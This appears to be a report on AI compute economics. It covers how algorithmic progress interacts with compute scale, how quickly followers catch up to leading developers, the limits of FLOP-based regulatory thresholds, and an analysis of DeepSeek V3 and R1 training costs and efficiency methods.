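If the largest gains grow with scale, better algorithms favour developers who already have compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress increased compute efficiency by a factor of 20 for a developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP and by a factor of 3,360 for one training with about a million times more. The switch to the Transformer also increased the benefit of adding compute, because a tenfold increase now cut reducible loss by 19% instead of 14%. Algorithmic advances can therefore strengthen the link between compute and capability, though people usually cite them as the reason it is weakening.

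*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the idea. Let T be training compute and A the quality of algorithms, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A beyond 100 has no effect until the developer gets more compute. If AI worked this way, a cap on compute would eventually stop progress, however many good ideas researchers had.

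In practice the effect is milder, because some improvements help at any size. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, they estimated that two compute-dependent innovations, the Transformer and mixture of experts, gave 20- to 50-fold and 7- to 11-fold gains. The compute-independent gains were smaller, at about 1.7-fold each for rotary embeddings (the newer encoding of word order) and layer normalisation. Some of these estimates are rough. The 11-fold figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with a Llama model that differed in many other ways, and Gundlach and colleagues, reviewing other studies, put the gain at twofold or less.

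Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models of two sizes. A gain below 1 means that the innovation made training less efficient:

| Innovation | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of the above plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

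The first two methods simplify the Transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, and the researchers had classed both as compute-dependent. Both came closer to the baseline in the larger model, but neither beat it. The supposedly compute-independent methods became less useful in the larger model. The experiment covered only two sizes and a fixed number of training steps, so it is hard to say whether that decline would continue. If it did, these methods would help small developers most, the opposite of the Transformer's pattern.

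Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting hardware can't stop progress, because researchers can keep finding compute-independent improvements even if the supply of chips is frozen. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Both conclusions can be true, because a developer with a fixed budget would still make modest gains like those in the table but would miss the increasing returns that made the Transformer so valuable.

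### How far the small experiments reach

The weakest part of Gundlach and colleagues' argument is how far it extrapolates. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and their LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much compute, so a small error in slope can produce a very large error in the estimate. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the study, which Epoch AI discusses, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and estimated a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

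The total gain is more sensitive to these variations than the share from the two scale-dependent changes, which still account for most of it. But that result depends on the LSTM line being right, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiments may understate the Transformers' advantage, because they used passages of only 128 tokens and Transformers tend to do better with longer ones.

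Translation results from 2017 offer a partial check at larger scale. According to Sanderson and colleagues' figures, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at least matched an older system that had used 23 times as much. A larger Transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, matched a different system that had used 52 times as much. This increase fits the theory, but two comparisons against different systems can't establish a trend. Both ratios are also below the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2017. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimates a gain of only 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, but its formula assumes that the Transformer reduces loss by the same proportion at every scale. They also tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted the data about equally well, so historical data alone can't show whether the Transformer's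 advantage grows with scale.

Scale-dependence also can't explain all the progress since then. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest of both improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, well below the 44 expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

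All the designs they tested were Transformers, so their modest 3.7 is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes since 2017 have added little in small runs. Patel and Han suspect that the figure understates the value of those changes. Many of them keep very large runs from breaking down, which is of little use to a developer who can't afford such a run. They also suspect that carefully filtered data helps small models more than large ones, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. If both suspicions are right, better designs are most useful to the developers with the most compute, and better data helps everyone else more.

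The evidence that better algorithms favour developers with more compute therefore comes mostly from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, which every leading developer made years ago. Reinforcement learning and newer ways of scaling a mixture of experts may have similar effects, but Gundlach and colleagues covered innovations only up to 2023 and tested neither. Epoch AI would like someone to repeat the experiments with much larger models and include data and post-training.

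## Reaching a capability level versus holding the lead

When training becomes more efficient, developers with little compute can build models they couldn't build before, and developers with a lot of compute can build better models than before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines both effects in one model, which shows how a capability can spread to thousands of developers without the leader losing its lead.

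### Two effects of cheaper training

In the model, money buys operations and operations buy performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts money into operations, and it improves as chips deliver more operations per dollar. The function f_a converts operations into performance, p, and it improves as algorithms do. Performance is a directly measurable quantity, such as loss.

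Improvements in either function have two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance over time, for the leader as well as everyone else. Ho and colleagues looked for both effects in their benchmark data. In one group of 12 models with similar capabilities, they found that the compute needed fell about fivefold a year.

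Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on each training run, a company spends $100 million and a research group spends $10 million. A new capability costs $2 billion to train at first, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. The laboratory can afford it by year two, when it costs $200 million, the company by year four and the research group by year six. By year six, the laboratory's $1 billion buys a training run that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. The laboratory therefore gets the capability first and has a much better model by the time the others get it.

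This example keeps every budget constant and gives everyone the same methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that real leaders do better than the leader in this example. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. It published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. But the example also assumes that developers can use only models they train themselves. A leader that rents out its model or releases the weights lets others use the capability without paying to train a model.

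### Ceilings, lock-in and contests

Pilz and colleagues describe three situations that change how much a lead is worth. One is a task with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement is of little use. A ceiling can also be practical. If a voice assistant only has to recognise twenty commands, a better understanding of rare words won't make it more useful. Near the ceiling, the leader gains almost nothing from more efficiency, while the access effect continues to bring followers closer.

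Winner-takes-all effects can preserve a leader's influence over the market even after a ceiling on capability has ended its technical advantage. Google, for example, built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, so customers might stay even if a competitor's model were just as good. Early profits can also pay for the scale that gives a company lower costs than later entrants.

In zero-sum competition, value comes only from doing better than an opponent. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit from a small price difference, and a lawyer needs a better argument than the other side's. So a small advantage can still be worth a great deal, even close to the best possible performance.

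The model's curves are illustrative and not fitted to data, so a government or company would have to put in numbers to estimate how long a lead will last.

### How long catching up takes

Suppose a leader reaches a capability using C operations, and a follower has only C/G. G is the compute gap. Better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of a each year, and the follower's own compute grows by a factor of g each year. After T years, the capability takes C/a^T operations and the follower has (C/G) × g^T. It catches up when these are equal:

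(C/G) × g^T = C/a^T

(a × g)^T = G

T = ln(G)/ln(a × g)

If the gap is tenfold and methods improve threefold a year, a follower that never adds chips (g = 1) takes about 25 months to close the gap. A follower whose compute grows fourfold a year takes about 11 months. One that spends the same amount every year takes about 19 months, because cheaper chips alone give it a g of roughly 1.4. The time depends on the logarithm of the gap, so a hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold one.

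The answer depends heavily on the rate of progress, a, and estimates of it vary widely. The table uses a tenfold gap and three values of a: Whitfill's rough correction, the round figure of 3, and MIRI's median for catching up.

| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Follower adds no chips (g = 1) | Follower's compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 20 years | 18 months |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 11 months |
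| 16 | 10 months | 7 months |

Stopping the follower from getting more chips would delay it by almost two decades if methods improve slowly, since nearly all its catching up would then come from its own chips. If methods improve sixteenfold a year, the delay would be about three months. So the case for controlling a capability through chips is much stronger when algorithmic progress is slow, or when the follower can't share in it. Chip controls would also be more effective if new methods helped large training runs more than small ones, because a follower limited to small runs would benefit less.

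The leader's own growth doesn't appear in the formula because the target is fixed, but it does matter for holding the lead. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's doesn't grow, the gap in compute will widen from tenfold to 640-fold in three years. With a = 3, the follower will then need 5.9 years to match a capability the leader reaches at that point. If both grow fourfold a year, the gap stays tenfold and the follower stays 11 months behind for as long as the growth lasts.

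*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. In the case where the leader's compute is growing and the follower's is constant, the follower is where the leader was 11 months ago but needs 2.1 years to reach the leader's current level. Treating the 11-month lag as the safe length of a pause would underestimate it by more than a year. In the paper's model, the follower also learns from the leader's methods, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. This helps less as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy.

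### The argument that everyone converges

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further than Pilz and colleagues. They argue that the leader's advantage itself will eventually become negligible, even over "meek" developers whose budgets are small and never grow. The argument has four premises:

1. Loss falls with training compute C according to L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, so no amount of compute brings it below 1.7.
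2. Everyone shares in general progress. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so a constant budget buys 3.9 times as much effective compute (operations adjusted for better methods) each year.
3. Frontier developers also raise their spending about 3.6-fold a year, so their effective compute grows 14-fold.
4. A small difference in loss means a small difference in what the models are useful for.

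The first three premises determine the gap in loss after t years, where C₀ is the compute both developers start with:

gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between them must do so too. In the paper's main example, both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The formula gives:

| Year | Frontier developer's spending | Meek developer's spending | Gap in loss |
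|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | $1,000 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the frontier developer outspends the meek developer by a larger factor every year. With the exponent from an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years. Nobody will spend $110 trillion on a training run, but if the frontier developer's spending stops growing, the meek developer catches up sooner.

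The arithmetic is sound if the first three premises hold. The second premise is optimistic, since leaders keep some methods secret and some methods work best in large runs, but convergence requires only that shared progress continue at some positive rate. The first premise describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it applies to reinforcement learning and to models trained on their own output, where a developer with more compute may be teaching its model different things than a developer with less compute would.

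The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. To defend it, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to MMLU scores, and found that the gap in scores also opens and then closes. But no model in their data scored above 80%, so the fitted curve levels off there, and this ceiling partly causes the convergence. They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the observer needs about 13 tokens when the gap in loss is 0.20 and about 265 when it is 0.01, but 265 tokens is still only a long paragraph.

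The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that commercial models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best available at any price. They expected this because efficiency gains in running models compound with gains in training them. When they used the number of parameters as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or even growing. Prices are a better guide to what customers can use than to what a small developer can train, so the price result is only weak support for the training argument.

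### Which measures converge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conclusion depends on how people measure capability. Three of its five authors also wrote *Meek Models*, so the paper partly corrects their own work.

A measure is called "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually disappears even though one's effective compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without an upper limit, assuming it grows reasonably smoothly, is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute.

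That rate is extremely slow. When compute rises from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP, the natural log of the natural log rises only from 3.8 to 4.5. A measure proportional to log C already grows too fast, because with the growth rates from *Meek Models*, the gap in log₁₀(C) widens by 0.55 every year indefinitely. In practice, then, the main question is whether the measure has a limit.

The difficulty is that the same ability can often be measured both ways. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, and failing any one ruins it. A model that fails 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while a model that fails 0.1% has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. Their success rates on a single step differ by less than one percentage point, but the second model can handle tasks ten times as long.

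Fogelson and colleagues apply this to the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. They start a frontier developer and a meek one at GPT-4's level in 2023 and assume that the frontier horizon doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate. The meek developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their formulas give these results:

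| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Meek horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Meek success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | Over 99.9% | 97% |

The paper says these are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show how the gap between the same two models can matter much more to one user than to another. After ten years, a programmer who gives the model one-hour jobs and checks the results would hardly notice which of the two she was using. A company that wants to hand over a whole project would find the meek model useless for it.

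Benchmark scores have the same ambiguity. A score can't exceed 100%, so scores converge. But each halving of a model's error rate takes many times more compute than the last, and a user who cares about each further halving will always prefer the bigger model. The difference between one error in a thousand and one in a million might matter a great deal to a hospital but wouldn't to someone sorting holiday photographs.

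Even when a measure converges, the gap can grow first. In the table, the gap on one-hour tasks widens from 22 percentage points in year two to 27 in year five before it closes. A government making decisions during those years faces a real concentration of capability, whatever happens in the long run.

### Pathogens, hacking and contests

A capability is bounded if reaching it is enough to cause harm. If a model can reliably guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it matters little that another model is better at biology. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) argues that American export controls might keep China behind the United States, but may not keep it from ever reaching certain capabilities, because better algorithms can get it there despite the controls. Fogelson and colleagues also conclude that chip controls delay bounded capabilities but don't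 permanently prevent them.

The delay may still be useful because it gives a government time to screen orders for synthetic DNA or have software companies fix the flaws that the leader's new model finds. Suppose a criminal group has a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute and a constant budget, so that cheaper chips raise its compute 1.4-fold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, the group would need more than six years to train a model as capable as the leader's is today. A state with a tenth of the leader's compute would need far less time. But the group doesn't have to train anything if someone publishes the weights or if it can steal them. Not all dangerous capabilities start at the frontier, either. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same period. Pilz and colleagues worry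 that similar tools could help someone design a weapon.

Less exotic capabilities spread the same way. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that Meta's Llama models of every size have improved steadily on benchmarks, so the same modest hardware can run more capable models each year. Mertens and colleagues point out that cheaper models below the frontier benefit both ordinary and malicious users.

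Hacking depends partly on reaching a capability level, since a model either can or can't reproduce a known software flaw. But attackers also care about how many targets they can hit, how fast they work and whether they can adapt as a defender responds, and none of these has an obvious limit. A defender with a better model may find the flaws first. Pilz and colleagues add that even when the models are equally good, a leader can run far more copies to look for attacks. In biology the lead may give much less protection, because a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

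Trading and military competition depend more directly on relative strength, and chess shows why absolute improvement doesn't decide the outcome. A program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, but it still tends to lose to programs with more compute. Suppose a program's playing strength rises with the square root of its compute, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of both players. With ten times its opponent's compute, it wins 76% of games, and with 1,000 times, it wins 97%. If the winner gets all the rewards, the weaker program's owner gains nothing from its ability to beat every human.

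Real contests depend on more than who has the better model. An army with better targeting software can still lose to one with more drones. But where the outcome depends mainly on the better model, a compute advantage can remain decisive long after the rival has reached every capability the leader has today.

### What a FLOP threshold captures

Several laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States the usual figure has been 10²⁶, from a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked. A regulator can check a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model, or even before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds on these grounds, as an imperfect but objective measure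 of risk.

A fixed number of operations doesn't correspond to a fixed capability. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, well below the European threshold. By then, a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will be as capable as one that would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. Meanwhile, more developers can afford 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law covers more models that are far behind the frontier.

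Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. A legislator who wants to watch the leaders should raise it as their training runs grow. If those runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ should rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years. A legislator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability should instead lower it to 3.7 × 10²³ over the same period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 1,700.

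The European debate has mostly been about raising the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision along with a way for developers to contest the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law. By April 2026 it hadn't committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The question became more pressing on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)).

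*The Closing Window* (2026), by contrast, argues that if a catastrophically dangerous model needs less compute each year, governments must keep lowering the threshold, and developers will eventually be able to train such a model on small clusters that nobody monitors. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) similarly argues against relying on what it calls the "Big Compute" paradigm, in which dangerous models always need large, visible data centres.

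Developers can also stay below a training threshold without finding a better way to train from scratch. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several routes, including adapting an existing model, reusing parts of one, and spending more compute on each answer. None of the legal regimes it compares places duties on inference, so a model can become more capable after training without triggering new obligations. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

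A regulator can still use a threshold that rises with the frontier to decide which models to test first, and new dangers will often appear at the frontier first. A threshold that falls to keep up with a fixed danger can work for only a limited time. In *Meek Models*, $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. If methods improve threefold and hardware 1.4-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would cost $1,000 to train in about eight years. If methods improve sixteenfold a year, as MIRI has it, that would take less than four. Both periods could be longer if the gains depend on scale, but a law that covers $1,000 training runs would apply to an enormous number of ordinary computer users.

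## Why followers spend less than pioneers

Finding a better method usually costs far more than using it afterwards. The best-known cheap follower is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models came close to the leading American models in December 2024 and January 2025, apparently for a few million dollars.

### What the published costs cover

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated V3's cost by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek later used the same method for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3:

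| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: adapting to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: first reasoning model (R1-Zero) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: producing examples to learn from | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training the released model | 41,000 | $82,000 |
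| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

V3's total leaves out much of what it costs to develop a model. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and includes the chips only at an hourly rate, although DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster and needed the chips before it could start. The run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. At the same rate, using those chips for a full year would cost about $36 million. Post-training looks especially cheap partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from an R1-series model, whose training isn't in the total.

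The same document describes some of the missing research compute. To test two of V3's features, DeepSeek trained four models on 540 to 578 billion tokens each, using about 21 billion parameters per token. By the 6ND rule, those four runs took about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twelfth of V3's pre-training compute. They are only a few of the experiments DeepSeek chose to publish.

The R1 figure is even narrower, because it covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) disclosed it in Nature eight months after R1's release. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. The figure also leaves out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek mentions in the updated preprint,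 *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

CTV News compared the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. But the $294,000 covers only the last stage of training R1, while Altman was describing the most expensive stage of training other models. Outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The estimate depends largely on which of the missing costs it includes.

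R1's reasoning stage was nonetheless cheaper than outsiders had expected. Epoch AI had estimated its cost at about $1 million, assuming that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, which accounts for most of the chip time, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step. DeepSeek capped the length of each answer, so R1-Zero can't have generated more than about 210 billion tokens.

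### Checking the number of operations

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule therefore gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The reported chip-hours support this figure. Dividing the operations by the time spent on pre-training gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or 23% of the peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for an H800. If all 671 billion parameters had worked on every token, the run would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each chip would have needed to run at four times that peak speed, which rules out Mertens and colleagues' figure for V3.

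*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the claim in another way. Its general formulas for training compute, developed independently of DeepSeek, predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3, close to the 2.8 million chip-hours reported. DeepSeek's run was efficient, but it still followed the usual relation between a model's size, the amount of training text and the compute required.

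Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of its speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards.

Ordinary progress explains part of that tenfold difference. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, about seven months before DeepSeek's V3. If methods improve threefold a year, seven months would account for a factor of about 2. At MIRI's sixteenfold rate, they would account for about 5. If the guess about o1 is right, DeepSeek gained the remaining factor of 2 to 5 in some other way.

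R1 also matched o1 in mathematics but did worse on factual recall. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2% on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it reported 30% for R1 and 47% for o1.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving in operations came from the mixture of experts. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of calculations with 256 smaller ones, called experts, plus a shared one that processes every token. For each token, the model scores the 256 experts and uses only the highest-scoring eight. Processing a token therefore takes about an eighteenth of the operations it would if every parameter were active.

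The practical saving is less than eighteenfold, because an ordinary model with 671 billion parameters would probably perform better than V3. Still, V3's base model (the version before post-training) beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's tests while using an eleventh as many parameters per token.

A mixture of experts wastes chips if a few experts get most of the tokens while the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowered the routing score of every overloaded expert and raised the score of every underused one after each training step.

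Compressed attention mainly saves memory when the model is running. Attention requires the chip to keep numbers in memory for every earlier token. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 compresses these to 576 and reconstructs what it needs from them. The saving also helps reinforcement learning, since the model writes millions of long answers during that training.

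Low-precision arithmetic saves time. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy calculations. Its chips can in theory perform 8-bit calculations twice as fast. This reduces the chip-hours needed for training but not the number of operations (FLOP).

An 8-bit format has only 256 possible values, and a single extreme number can force all the others in a calculation to share a few of those values. DeepSeek therefore divided the numbers into small groups, each with its own scale, and added up intermediate results at higher precision. It tested the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. A developer that copies the method can skip those tests.

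For R1, DeepSeek used a cheaper form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and each one earns a reward, r. The training signal for an answer is

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well an answer should do, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

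### Why repeating a discovery costs less

An invented example shows where a follower saves money. A pioneer explores two lines of research, each with 20 plausible methods, and every test costs $5 million. In the first line, none of the methods work, so the pioneer spends $100 million and learns only that. In the second, one method works, and the pioneer can expect to find it after about ten tests. The final training run then costs $20 million. The followers know different amounts about the result:

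| Developer | Expected cost of tests | Final run | Share spent on the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | $152.5 million | $20 million | 12% |
| Knows which line succeeded | $52.5 million | $20 million | 28% |
| Has narrowed it to four methods | $12.5 million | $20 million | 62% |
| Knows the exact method | $5 million | $20 million | 80% |

Just knowing that a result is possible saves the follower $100 million here, because it never starts the line of research that fails. That knowledge also gives the follower a reason to continue after nine failed tests, when a pioneer might have given up. Published papers can narrow the search, and a researcher who moves from the pioneer to the follower may know which method worked. But the follower still has to pay for the final run, however much it knows about the search.

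For example, a small team of academics came close to matching DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold 2 while knowing only its general design. They built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, and DeepMind didn't publish the details until the day RoseTTAFold came out. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90%.

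Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argues that o1 gave competitors an immediate incentive to try the same approach. DeepSeek then published R1's weights and a detailed account of its training, so the next followers had much less to work out.

The four months may overstate how long the copying took. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead may have been longer than the gap between release dates.

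### Do the savings close a tenfold gap?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI judges a saving by whether it helps the developer with less compute more than the one with more, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

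A poorer developer could pass this test by inventing better methods faster than its rivals. It has some reason to risk untried methods, since a failure wastes less money in a small run than in a huge one. But inventing methods takes experiments, and richer developers can run more of them and pay more for researchers. Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, produced the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

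That record is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute, and Sastry and colleagues make the same point about the Transformer. Rich companies may have been first because they employed the right people.

Copying also narrows the gap less than the invented example might suggest. A follower that learns a method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader keeps improving. The leader can also copy, most easily from companies that publish their work. For example, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, said GRPO, a published method, had greatly accelerated reinforcement learning research at most American laboratories.

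Spending records offer a partial check on how much followers save. In the example, a developer that can copy spends a much larger share of its budget on the final run. MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) disclosed their R&D compute spending as they prepared to go public. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares these figures with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. For each company, it takes the models released from one quarter after the spending period began and converts their training compute into dollars.

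Final runs took up less than half of the spending at all three companies. MiniMax spent a larger share on them than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, but Zhipu didn't fit the pattern, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive. Both Chinese companies were still paying for a lot of experiments. These shares don't show how much the two companies saved, because a follower could use the money it saves on one search to start another.

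Training on a stronger model's outputs passes the test better than inventing or copying methods, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap several times over. Overall, Epoch AI judges from patchy evidence that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier, though a large enough breakthrough might change that. It cites research finding that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms in the same field raise their research spending by 10%. That suggests spillovers are modest, but market value is a very indirect measure of how much compute a laboratory saves.

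R1 roughly matched o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute, but reasoning was a new method then, and the useful amount of reinforcement learning was still small enough for almost any serious developer to afford. Three tenfold increases would raise the cost of that stage from $294,000 to $294 million. A follower can therefore do unusually well just after a breakthrough and lose ground as the leaders scale it up. OpenAI had also announced o1 four months before R1 came out, and matching it was easier than matching whatever OpenAI was training by then.

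### Whether scarcity makes developers more inventive

The opposing view is that a shortage of chips leads to inventions that make chips less important. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of AI models, argues that scarcity probably encouraged DeepSeek to develop compressed attention and the training method GRPO. It also points to MiniMax's M1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Next, which use linear attention. This takes less compute than the Transformer's usual attention method but is riskier. Chinese companies shared much of this work openly, including the software for running models efficiently, so each could build on the others' findings.

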